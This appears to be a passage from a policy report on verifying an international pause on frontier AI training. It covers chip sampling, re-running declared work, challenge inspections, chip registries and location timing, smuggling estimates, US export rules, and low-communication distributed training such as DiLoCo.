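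Shavit's full calculation includes the chance that a sampled chip holds a useful snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one after 30 days. The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many H100s inspectors would have to check each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Checks a year, owner of 100,000 H100s | Checks a year, 10 million H100s |
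|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures apply to runs of at least twice the listed size, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit would not prove a violation. They also hold almost unchanged for violators who use fewer chips over a longer time, because inspectors then have more rounds in which to catch them. Shavit calculates that spreading out a run this way raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5 percent.

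Shavit estimates that enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The chip stock is now about twice as large as Shavit assumed, and the draft treaty's cap is ten times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcing that cap by sampling would take roughly 4,600 inspectors if the chips ran at the speed Shavit assumed. That would be expensive but not absurd for governments that had agreed to stop an industry of this size.

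The larger obstacle is that many existing chips lack the security features the design needs, and owners may not be able to add them. Companies also use AI chips for other work, such as climate models. Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until inspectors could reliably tell such work from training, but a violator would try to get its own chips exempted.

### Re-running samples of the work

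The verifier can test whether a record of permitted work is accurate by repeating randomly chosen parts of that work. For inference, the verifier gives the declared model some of the same prompts and compares its answers with the recorded ones. For a permitted small training run, the verifier starts from one saved version of the model, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved version. Small differences are normal because even identical chips do not reproduce training exactly.

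The same sampling arithmetic applies to declared pieces of work as to chips. But sampling only tests work that the operator declared, so the verifier still needs compute accounting to show that there was no other work.

A dishonest operator could also submit false records of work that reproduce perfectly when rerun. It might hide finished weights in the data and supply "training" code that copies them into the model. It might combine parts of different runs into one invented history, with errors only where the parts meet, which a random sample would probably miss. To account for chip-hours that would otherwise look suspicious, it could declare the same inference job twice or add pointless calculations.

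Baker and colleagues propose counter-tests for each of these. For example, the verifier can require a random starting point and a random order for the training data, and check whether the model remembers the examples it saw most recently, as a model in training normally does. Experiments support some of these tests, but nobody has shown that they stop every false history. Reinforcement learning is again harder to test because the model generates much of its data during the run, so no one can fix the order in advance. Shavit called finding a secure and efficient method an open problem in 2023, and Baker and colleagues still listed it as one in 2025.

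### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six largely independent layers. A fully developed layer could answer all four questions about sites and their use, and the others would serve as backups if it failed. Below is their view of how ready each layer was in July 2025.

| Layer | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Versions exist but are probably not secure enough; some chips may need replacing |
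| Network taps | Possible to add to existing servers; the strongest need new hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Possible to add to existing sites; several technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready to use |
| Interviews with staff | Ready to use |
| National intelligence | Already in use for other agreements |

The three layers that rely on people are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. The three technical layers would give inspectors more information, but violators could probably get around them until research advances. Satellite images, on-site searches for hidden clusters, cameras and design checks are only supplements in this scheme, because Baker and colleagues think a violator could evade each of them even if the verifier carried them out well.

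Scher and Thiergart came to a similar view in 2024. They found that most methods needed years of research. One of the exceptions was a secure processor beside each chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it may contact. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agreements that states might want and examines how they could verify each one. IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the report, says on its web page of the same name that the group made pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make its conclusions more robust. That approach is right for a pause between rivals, because the inspected state may have excellent engineers.

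Practical work is still small. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model without exposing confidential material. Donors granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure devices that monitor chips, and announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for related hardware. Replacing 4 million chips would cost more than 8,000 times as much as this funding.

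Companies have also entered the field. Lucid Computing works mainly on checking where chips are. Amodo Design argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification technology would let both countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. The argument is reasonable, but Amodo has an interest in it. A trial at a working data center, in which a skilled team tried to train a model without the inspectors noticing, would provide stronger evidence.

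### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to having them. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

How much on-site monitors would see depends on their access. With job schedules, training records and the freedom to question staff, they could learn things that power meters don't show. During OpenAI's September pause, for example, they could have checked which models were running and whether those models were using tools. They could also have noticed if the company restarted a run early.

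Embedded evaluators would still depend on the company's own records. An evaluator who reads the job schedule would miss any job left off it, unless someone else had counted the chips and accounted for their hours. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI also would not see a competitor's cluster, a military project or a hidden site abroad. And a foreign government would have little reason to trust an evaluator whom an American company had chosen and admitted. Embedded evaluators could therefore help a national regulator check a domestic pause, but an international verifier would need inspectors whom the other side accepted.

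### Visits at short notice

Routine inspections cover declared sites. To inspect a suspicious, undeclared warehouse, the parties need challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one party requests because it suspects another.

Existing treaties offer procedures for inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military use. In states that have accepted its Additional Protocol, it can demand access to a location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building at a site its inspectors are already visiting. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with possible AI equivalents.

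The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter, while inspectors watch the exits and record departing vehicles. Inside, the host can use "managed access", which allows it to cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to some rooms, which they choose at random. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

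In five days, an owner could stop a training run and delete the files, but could not empty a large data center unnoticed. To remove 12,500 servers in 108 hours, the owner would have to drive about 116 an hour past the inspectors at the gate. But a cluster of 16 H100s would fit in a van that left before the team arrived. Challenge inspections on these terms would therefore be a good test for large hidden sites but not for small clusters. An AI agreement could shorten the notice to two hours, which would also make it harder to destroy records.

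The record of such inspections is discouraging. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, but a government that requests an inspection is openly accusing another, and it looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea where it suspected nuclear waste was stored. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could report the refusal to the UN Security Council but could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

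Random routine visits don't imply an accusation, because everyone receives them. Shavit points out that Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in return for the right to inspect American missiles in the same way. An AI agreement should settle as much as possible through routine visits. When a finding is doubtful, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific point, and only later demand closer monitoring or a temporary halt of the cluster.

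### What the inspectors might take with them

A state may refuse inspections and internal monitoring because it fears espionage. Model weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars, and the same data center may also serve the armed forces. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report by Harack and colleagues, concedes that a scheme suited to road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Its ideal is a method that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could come close to this.

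The main proposal is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The host brings in its code, data and weights, the verifier's tests run there, and only a short answer leaves the room. The verifier would supply and protect the machines, while the host would control the exits and might surround the room with metal to block radio signals. Before the test, the host would hand over only fingerprints of its records, which commit it to one version without revealing the content.

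A short answer protects the weights well, because "compliant" or "not compliant" is a single bit, while the largest Llama 3 model takes up about 6.5 trillion bits. It protects ideas less well, because an inspector who worked out a better training method could describe it in a few sentences. The parties might therefore use fixed tests with no human present, but they leave no way to follow up a strange result, and a violator who knows the tests can prepare for them. Baker and colleagues also mention human auditors who volunteer to live in physical isolation, an option they take from Harack and colleagues. Another option they mention is AI auditors whose memory the host could erase afterwards, though it is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough for that role.

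Monitoring devices could be used to spy or do damage. To prevent this, both sides could agree on one simple, open design, and the host could take apart a random sample of the devices. Inspectors would read the devices on site with an escort, as the IAEA does, so that the devices need no outside connection. A host that does not want inspectors on site could send selected servers to a neutral place with their storage drives removed.

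All these remedies are limited by the need for each side to trust some hardware. The most advanced chips come from very few suppliers, nearly all closer to one side than to the other. Scher and Thiergart consider mutually trusted computers hard to achieve. A chip with a hidden flaw could leak secrets to the verifier or falsify the result in the host's favor. Comparing results across different makes of chip helps the verifier guard against a flaw in one make.

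Any form of verification reveals some information. A list of a country's data centers would show a rival how much computing power the country has and could help the rival choose targets in a war. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Governments are likely to be more protective of what a military cluster computes. They might let inspectors seal its power supply, which reveals almost nothing about the work, but refuse to let anyone re-run samples of its computations.

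## Accounting for chips and checking where they are

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Another way to look for unknown sites is to start from the chips. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and every chip has to go somewhere. If the number at declared sites falls short of the number produced, some chips may be running at an undeclared site, even if no satellite has seen the building. The calculation is a subtraction:

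- Missing chips = chips produced − unsold stock and chips in transit − chips at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed

Chip accounting works well alongside satellite images because a violator would have to evade each in a different way. Counts of factory shipments would still include the chips in an underground data center, and satellites could still photograph cooling towers if sales records were forged. The drawback is that a verifier might learn that 40,000 chips were missing without learning where to search for them.

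The count also has to be very accurate. An error of half a percent in a stock of 20 million would be 100,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Estimates based on sales figures cannot be that precise. A verifier would need a chip registry, which records each chip's serial number, holder and location.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Counting chips is most practical at the start of the supply chain, where only a few companies make the key parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

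| Stage | What to count | Who holds the records | How chips could drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers and working chips per wafer | Almost entirely TSMC | Working chips recorded as defective |
| Memory and packaging | Memory stacks and finished packages | Three memory makers, mostly TSMC for packaging | Packaging at an unreported plant |
| Sale | Serial numbers and buyers | A few chip designers, then server assemblers | Shell companies as buyers |
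| Installation | Serial numbers at each site | Data center owners | Theft or diversion on the way |
| Resale | Transfers between owners | Many owners and dealers | Unreported sales |
| Scrapping | Destroyed chips | Every owner | Working chips reported as scrap |

Even at the factory, someone has to check the records, because not every chip on a wafer works and only the factory knows exactly how many do. If it reported that 80 percent worked when the true share was 85 percent, it could divert about 62,000 chips for every million it declared. Inspectors could check the test results and watch the factory destroy the rejects. They could also compare the chip count with memory sales. An H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 62,000 extra chips would need about 310,000 extra stacks.

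After the sale, records of the chips are spread across many more companies. The chip designer often delivers the chips to a firm that assembles servers, and the final owner may install those servers weeks or months later. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the verifier track each new chip through testing, packaging and installation, with transfers out of the monitored system forbidden by default. They think this would still work if the compute threshold fell, although it would become easier to steal enough chips in transit to reach it.

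Scrapping gets less attention but could become a large gap in the accounting during a long pause. If an owner of a million chips reported 3 percent as broken each year, 90,000 would leave the registry in three years. The verifier would have to collect the broken chips or watch their destruction rather than rely on the owner's report.

The concentrated supply chain helps less in China, where domestic factories make chips for Huawei, so counting chips there would require inspectors in those factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory the verifier could not track. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be so large and complex. Their analysis does not cover how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement, which is the hard part of a pause between rivals. Of the eight proposals they compare, only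 three include factory inspections and two include measures to detect illegal chip trading.

If tracking of new chips worked, none of them could reach a hidden site, so the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Existing chips would still be a problem, because no one has recorded where all of them are.

### What ownership data can and cannot show

The best public starting point is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which combines company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out how many chips each large owner has bought. Koopmanschap and Barten take their totals from it. They write of "chips", but the figures are probably H100-equivalents, the unit in which Epoch AI reports world totals. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), Epoch AI put the world's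 capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's later total breaks down as follows:

| Group | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese companies as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

The stock has grown since then. Epoch AI's survey of 96 data centers, which have 15.1 GW of IT power, allows a rough update to December 2026. At about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, a figure between those for Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, these sites would hold about 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that they have 46 percent of the world's capacity, which would make the total about 33 million. Given the uncertainty in that percentage alone, the total could be anywhere from 19 to 50 million. If 22 percent of the total still has no named owner, that would be about 7 million.

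Most of those chips are probably not hidden. "Other" is what remains after Epoch AI subtracts the largest buyers' purchases, and in its charts this group includes smaller owners it can identify, such as Tesla. A company may be in this group only because it never announced how many chips it bought. The Chinese group consists of chips that Epoch AI infers Chinese companies bought, mostly Huawei chips and models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI does not divide them by company, but the Chinese government presumably could.

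A verifier can know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI records who owns chips but not where they are or who uses them, and American companies also build data centers abroad. Named companies hold 78 percent of capacity and the site survey covers 46 percent, so at least 32 percent has a known owner but no surveyed site, if the two figures are comparable despite their different dates. A government could close much of that gap by requiring perhaps a dozen companies to list their sites, but the ownership data wouldn't show whether a company had left one out.

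Epoch AI says its data begin in 2022 and leave out unsold stock and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. The totals add up sales, so they may include chips that have since failed. Epoch AI publishes a range for most figures, and an error of 5 percent in a total of 20.2 million would equal the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. Their estimate is best read as a rough limit on hidden stock, not as evidence that anyone has hidden a million chips. A violator would still have to bring hidden chips together to use them in one large run.

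### Timing a chip's reply

A registry records where a chip should be. Location verification is a technical check that the chip is there. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the registry entry for that chip.

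The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance. The reply time then limits how far away the chip can be:

- Greatest possible distance = reply time ÷ 2 × signal speed

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a verifier's signal, travel took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the verifier. Slow equipment, indirect cables and deliberate delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. But an owner might use radio for part of the route, and radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a strict verifier would conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

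A chip's response time is often enough to identify its region. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds even by radio. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds cannot be in China, but the test would not show whether it is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

Finding the right building is much harder. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers 3.1 million square kilometers, about a third of China's area. Replies to several servers narrow this down, because the chip must be where all the circles overlap. But to place a chip within 10 km, a server would have to receive the reply within a tenth of a millisecond, and signing the reply may alone take longer. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if it knows that the chip cannot sign faster.

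The method is therefore better suited to export controls than to a pause. An export agency wants to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia has moved to China, while a pause verifier must tell whether a chip that is legally in China is at a declared site or at a hidden one 20 km away. Reply times from those two sites may differ by only 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network variation could hide.

A missing reply could be more informative than a received one. If every registered chip had to answer a challenge once a week, 10,000 chips going silent together would give the verifier a reason to visit their declared site. To avoid prompting a visit, the owner would have to keep the chips connected at a location consistent with the records, where inspectors could ask to see them. This method would not detect chips that were never registered, because they would not receive challenges.

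The method's security depends on owners being unable to copy the chips' keys. If an owner copied a chip's key onto a small computer near the server, that computer could answer the server while the chip worked elsewhere. If each chip has its own key, the owner would have to do this 10,000 times to hide 10,000 chips, unless one flaw exposed all the keys. The verifier also needs servers near every site and has to trust them, which is hard when the inspected state controls the buildings and cables around them.

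Many chips cannot be included yet. Older Nvidia chips such as the A100 are harder to check because they lack Confidential Computing, a feature Nvidia introduced with the H100 generation. Nvidia's tools also don't cover other companies' chips. Google holds about 25 percent of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google's own chips at its own sites therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total. Checking Huawei's chips would require a system that China was willing to build.

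### How soon chips could report more

A chip could in principle report what it has computed as well as where it is. Samar Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, reviews 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative.

Cloud companies' billing records get the best rating. They already show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but they don't cover computers that companies run for themselves. Rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identity get a lower rating, near-term, mainly because a customer refused by one company can split its work among several others.

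A meter inside the chip that counts operations needs research and development. One design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. There is enough space for them, since together they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed case beside the chip to monitor all its inputs and outputs. This processor is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and no one has published how much it would slow the chip. A third design would reuse the counters already in H100s. It is the cheapest of the three and, in Ansari's view, the weakest against a dishonest owner.

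Ansari's review finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A pause that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely on existing chips for most of its first five to eight years. Meanwhile, chip production may spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms everywhere.

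The review also covers how secure the hardware has to be. Ansari argues that it need not withstand every attack as long as it reveals tampering, which is how the IAEA's seals work. That standard is sensible for chips that inspectors can reach, but it helps much less with chips whose location nobody knows.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling affects the count because smuggled chips have false records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but some buyers have obtained them through other countries. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its figure for China, but they probably appear in the world total under another owner because the manufacturer sold them.

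Much of the public evidence comes from investigations and is measured in dollars. The nonprofit C4ADS examined trade from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million in Nvidia processors moving along regional routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to the Singapore company Megaspeed, which the United States and Singapore are investigating. A Vietnam Star article mentions US Justice Department investigations into rings that allegedly moved more than $160 million in chips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, citing a senator's office, mentions reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each.

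At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, these sums would correspond to the following numbers of chips:

| Evidence | Value | Equivalent in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments that C4ADS identified | $13.4 million | 430 | Documented by investigators |
| Justice Department investigations | $160 million | 5,100 | Alleged |
| Eight smuggling networks | At least $800 million | 26,000 | Cited by a senator's office |
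| Megaspeed's purchases | $4.6 billion | 147,000 | Diversion suspected; the company denies wrongdoing |

These numbers are only a guide to scale. Buyers often pay for whole servers or newer chips, which cost more than a single H100, and the cases may overlap, so we can't add them up. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that US prosecutors also charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. Two billion dollars would buy about 64,000 H100s. Smugglers have probably moved tens of thousands of chips, and possibly more than 100,000. That would be a small part of the world's stock but could fill one site large enough to matter.

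The Megaspeed case also shows why a verifier needs an independent count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Investigators in two countries still suspect diversion. A seller has a commercial reason to find that its customer is honest, and outsiders can't check its count without the serial numbers.

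### Law and practice in late 2026

The United States does not yet require chips to report their location. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original bill, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on covered products. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. It was still not law on December 2, when several members wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defense bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

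As introduced, the requirement would apply before a company exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, where most of the largest known sites are, and a pause would have to cover those chips too.

Another bill, which the Senate has passed and sent to the House, would reward people who report smuggling with 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. It would also protect them from dismissal and require an investigation of every credible report within 60 days. Such payments could also help a chip registry, because a dealer or technician may know about a diversion that no record shows.

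In December 2025, before any law required it, Nvidia introduced software that tracks where its chips are, and denied that the software included a "kill switch" for turning them off remotely (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*). Customers install the product, Fleet Intelligence, themselves. It estimates location from server data and message delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

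It was voluntary at first, but by early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would draw on the data in its audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

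TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 processors, and that Nvidia plans physical checks after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for refusing. Even if all those processors were the newest type, they would be only about 1 percent of the world's capacity. The software can help an honest company prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

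The November rule on foreign data centers has more force. The bureau published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 19, and it took effect that day. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they may not import. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another country on the rule's list.

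That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, for 8-bit numbers and the same for 16-bit numbers, so the rule avoids the ambiguity about number formats. The rule's limit equals about 760 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days and 10²⁵ in about a year.

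Satellites cannot reliably find 760 chips, so enforcement depends on records. The Commerce Department's export rule requires suppliers to ask data center operators who their customers are and who ultimately owns those customers. If an operator refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule counts linked data centers as one. Operators that already serve customers covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

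The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed every month. These reports would give the government part of a registry. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A verifier could compare those disclosures with the monthly reports.

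The license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees. This would be a serious gap in a pause. Epoch AI notes that many of these systems now run on large transformer models, the same general type as language models. Someone would still have to check that chips bought for recommendations were used only for that.

### From export enforcement to a shared registry

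Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against building tracking features into its chips and raised the possibility of backdoors and other security flaws. The concern is reasonable even if, as Nvidia says, its chips have no kill switch. Software that reports a chip's location to an American company for American audits also shows a rival how much computing power a customer has. A Chinese company also cannot easily prove that the next update will not add a remote shutdown.

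The US measures are also one-sided by design. The United States chooses the rules, and China gains nothing by complying. In a pause agreement, the United States would have to register its own chips on the same terms, and Chinese inspectors would need a way to check the count. The two governments could agree on a published design that can only sign challenges and report a location, not disable the chip. They could also place the timing servers under joint seal and send the results to both sides.

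A complete registry would require Chinese owners to declare chips that the United States says were smuggled. They would have good reason not to, because declaring the chips could expose their suppliers to prosecution. An agreement could offer an amnesty to owners who declared their chips within a fixed period, such as the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for registration. American officials might see that as a reward for smuggling, but without it, owners would be least likely to register the chips with the least reliable records.

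## Training spread over several sites

A verifier can use chip accounting to find out how many chips are missing, but those chips may be spread over several buildings. If a developer can train one model on chips at several sites, a rule applied to each site separately doesn't limit the size of a training run. How much this matters depends mostly on how large the sites are. Satellites can already see the buildings used in a run across a few large campuses, but they may not see any of those used if the run is spread over many small sites.

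*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates computers in several distant places, from decentralized training, in which independent contributors lend their computers and no central body is in charge. OpenAI used distributed training for GPT-4.5, while the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with contributors on several continents. A state or company that secretly broke a pause would presumably keep control of its machines, so distributed training is the greater worry for a verifier. But much of the public evidence on training over slow links comes from decentralized projects.

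### A few large campuses

Training across distant sites is usually data-parallel, which extends the cycle described earlier for chips in one building. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes a share of each batch proportional to its computing capacity, and combines its gradients with those of the other sites before the next step.

The sites cannot reduce communication much by using bigger batches. Above a certain batch size, extra data hardly improves the direction of the update, so a large run still needs many updates, and the sites must communicate after each one.

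Epoch AI's study of 23 linked sites drawing 10 GW shows what kind of network this requires. Its hypothetical run uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4, to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The run needs about 1.8 million updates, so finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds for each. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange between sites is about 1.15 million gigabits. Sending that over links of 6 million gigabits per second takes 0.19 seconds, and the signal needs another 0.024 seconds to travel the 4,800 km. Together, these take less than 5 percent of the 4.8 seconds, even if computing stops during the exchange.

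The links between sites would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only about $410 million.

The study assumed the case that is hardest to divide among sites, in which the whole run is pre-training. According to the study, much of the computation in a real run of that size would probably go into reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are easier to divide. The study also gave commercial reasons for using several sites. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid took over 55 months to process, and utilities were reluctant to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt.

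Companies have begun to spread training over several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft wants to link its large AI sites for the same purpose. Transformer reported that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich has called training across data centers "inevitable" at the scale developers are reaching, according to *Multicluster training*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website.

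Spreading training over several sites doesn't hide them, but the verifier has to add up their computing power. Suppose a pause required inspections only at sites above a million H100-equivalents. Two linked campuses of 700,000 each would escape inspection, although together they could train a model faster than Colossus 2. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by counting chips that work on a task together as one group. Inspectors would then have to check which declared sites were working together. In Epoch AI's design, they could look for the roughly 240 high-capacity optical switches that each site needs just for its links to neighboring sites.

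### How sites can exchange less

A method called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") removes much of the need for such links. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

- Change at one site = parameters at the last exchange − parameters after H steps
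- Average change = sum of the changes at all sites ÷ number of sites
- New parameters = parameters at the last exchange, updated with the average change

DiLoCo treats the average change like a gradient and adds momentum, so that movement in a consistent direction builds up over several exchanges. All the sites then continue from the new parameters. The researchers found that this method produced much better models than simply subtracting the average change, which would give the average of all the copies.

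Suppose two campuses train a model with 72.7 billion parameters over a link of 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for one connection inside a modern data center. At 16 bits per parameter, an update contains about 1,163 gigabits and takes about 2.9 seconds to send. If each training step took five seconds to compute and the campuses exchanged updates after every step, the chips would be idle for more than a third of the time. Exchanging updates every 100 steps would reduce the delay to about 0.03 seconds per step, or 0.6 percent of the computing time. Distance hardly matters, because 1,000 km of fiber adds only 0.005 seconds.

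A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while the chips keep training. With 24 fragments, each transfer in the example would take about 0.12 seconds.

Both versions still required every site to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) described a version without this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result. If a group breaks down, the others carry on and it rejoins later.

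The team tested this with simulated failures. If each chip fails once a year, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could drop failed parts and continue spent 58 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 percent when the chips were divided into eight independent groups. The team used only thousands of real chips, so the results for a million are simulated. They still weaken one practical reason for keeping a run in one place, the need for technicians to fix every fault quickly.

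Inspectors would also have to set a much lower speed limit on the outside link described earlier, which is meant to let a data center serve users but not take part in training. A limit slow enough to prevent ordinary training could still allow DiLoCo, which needs far less communication between sites.

### What the training loses

Less communication makes training less effective, and the effect grows with the number of sites. Between exchanges, the copies of the model learn from different data and become less alike. If two copies settle on different solutions, their average may perform worse than either one.

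Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that training eight copies of a model instead of one lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 copies would need about six times the computation of a normal run for the same result. No one has tested anything close to that number. The drop in quality seems to shrink as models grow, so the largest runs would lose the least.

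Google's small-scale experiments are consistent with this. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well as conventionally trained ones. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model kept its average score on text tests, but its average on image tests fell from 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and more training data to reduce such losses.

Sites can compress what they exchange by using fewer bits for each number, or by sending only the largest changes and holding the rest for a later exchange. In the Google tests, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and going to 1 bit by 83 percent. Sending only the largest changes can reduce the data sent by far more, as the Covenant-72B project showed in 2026.

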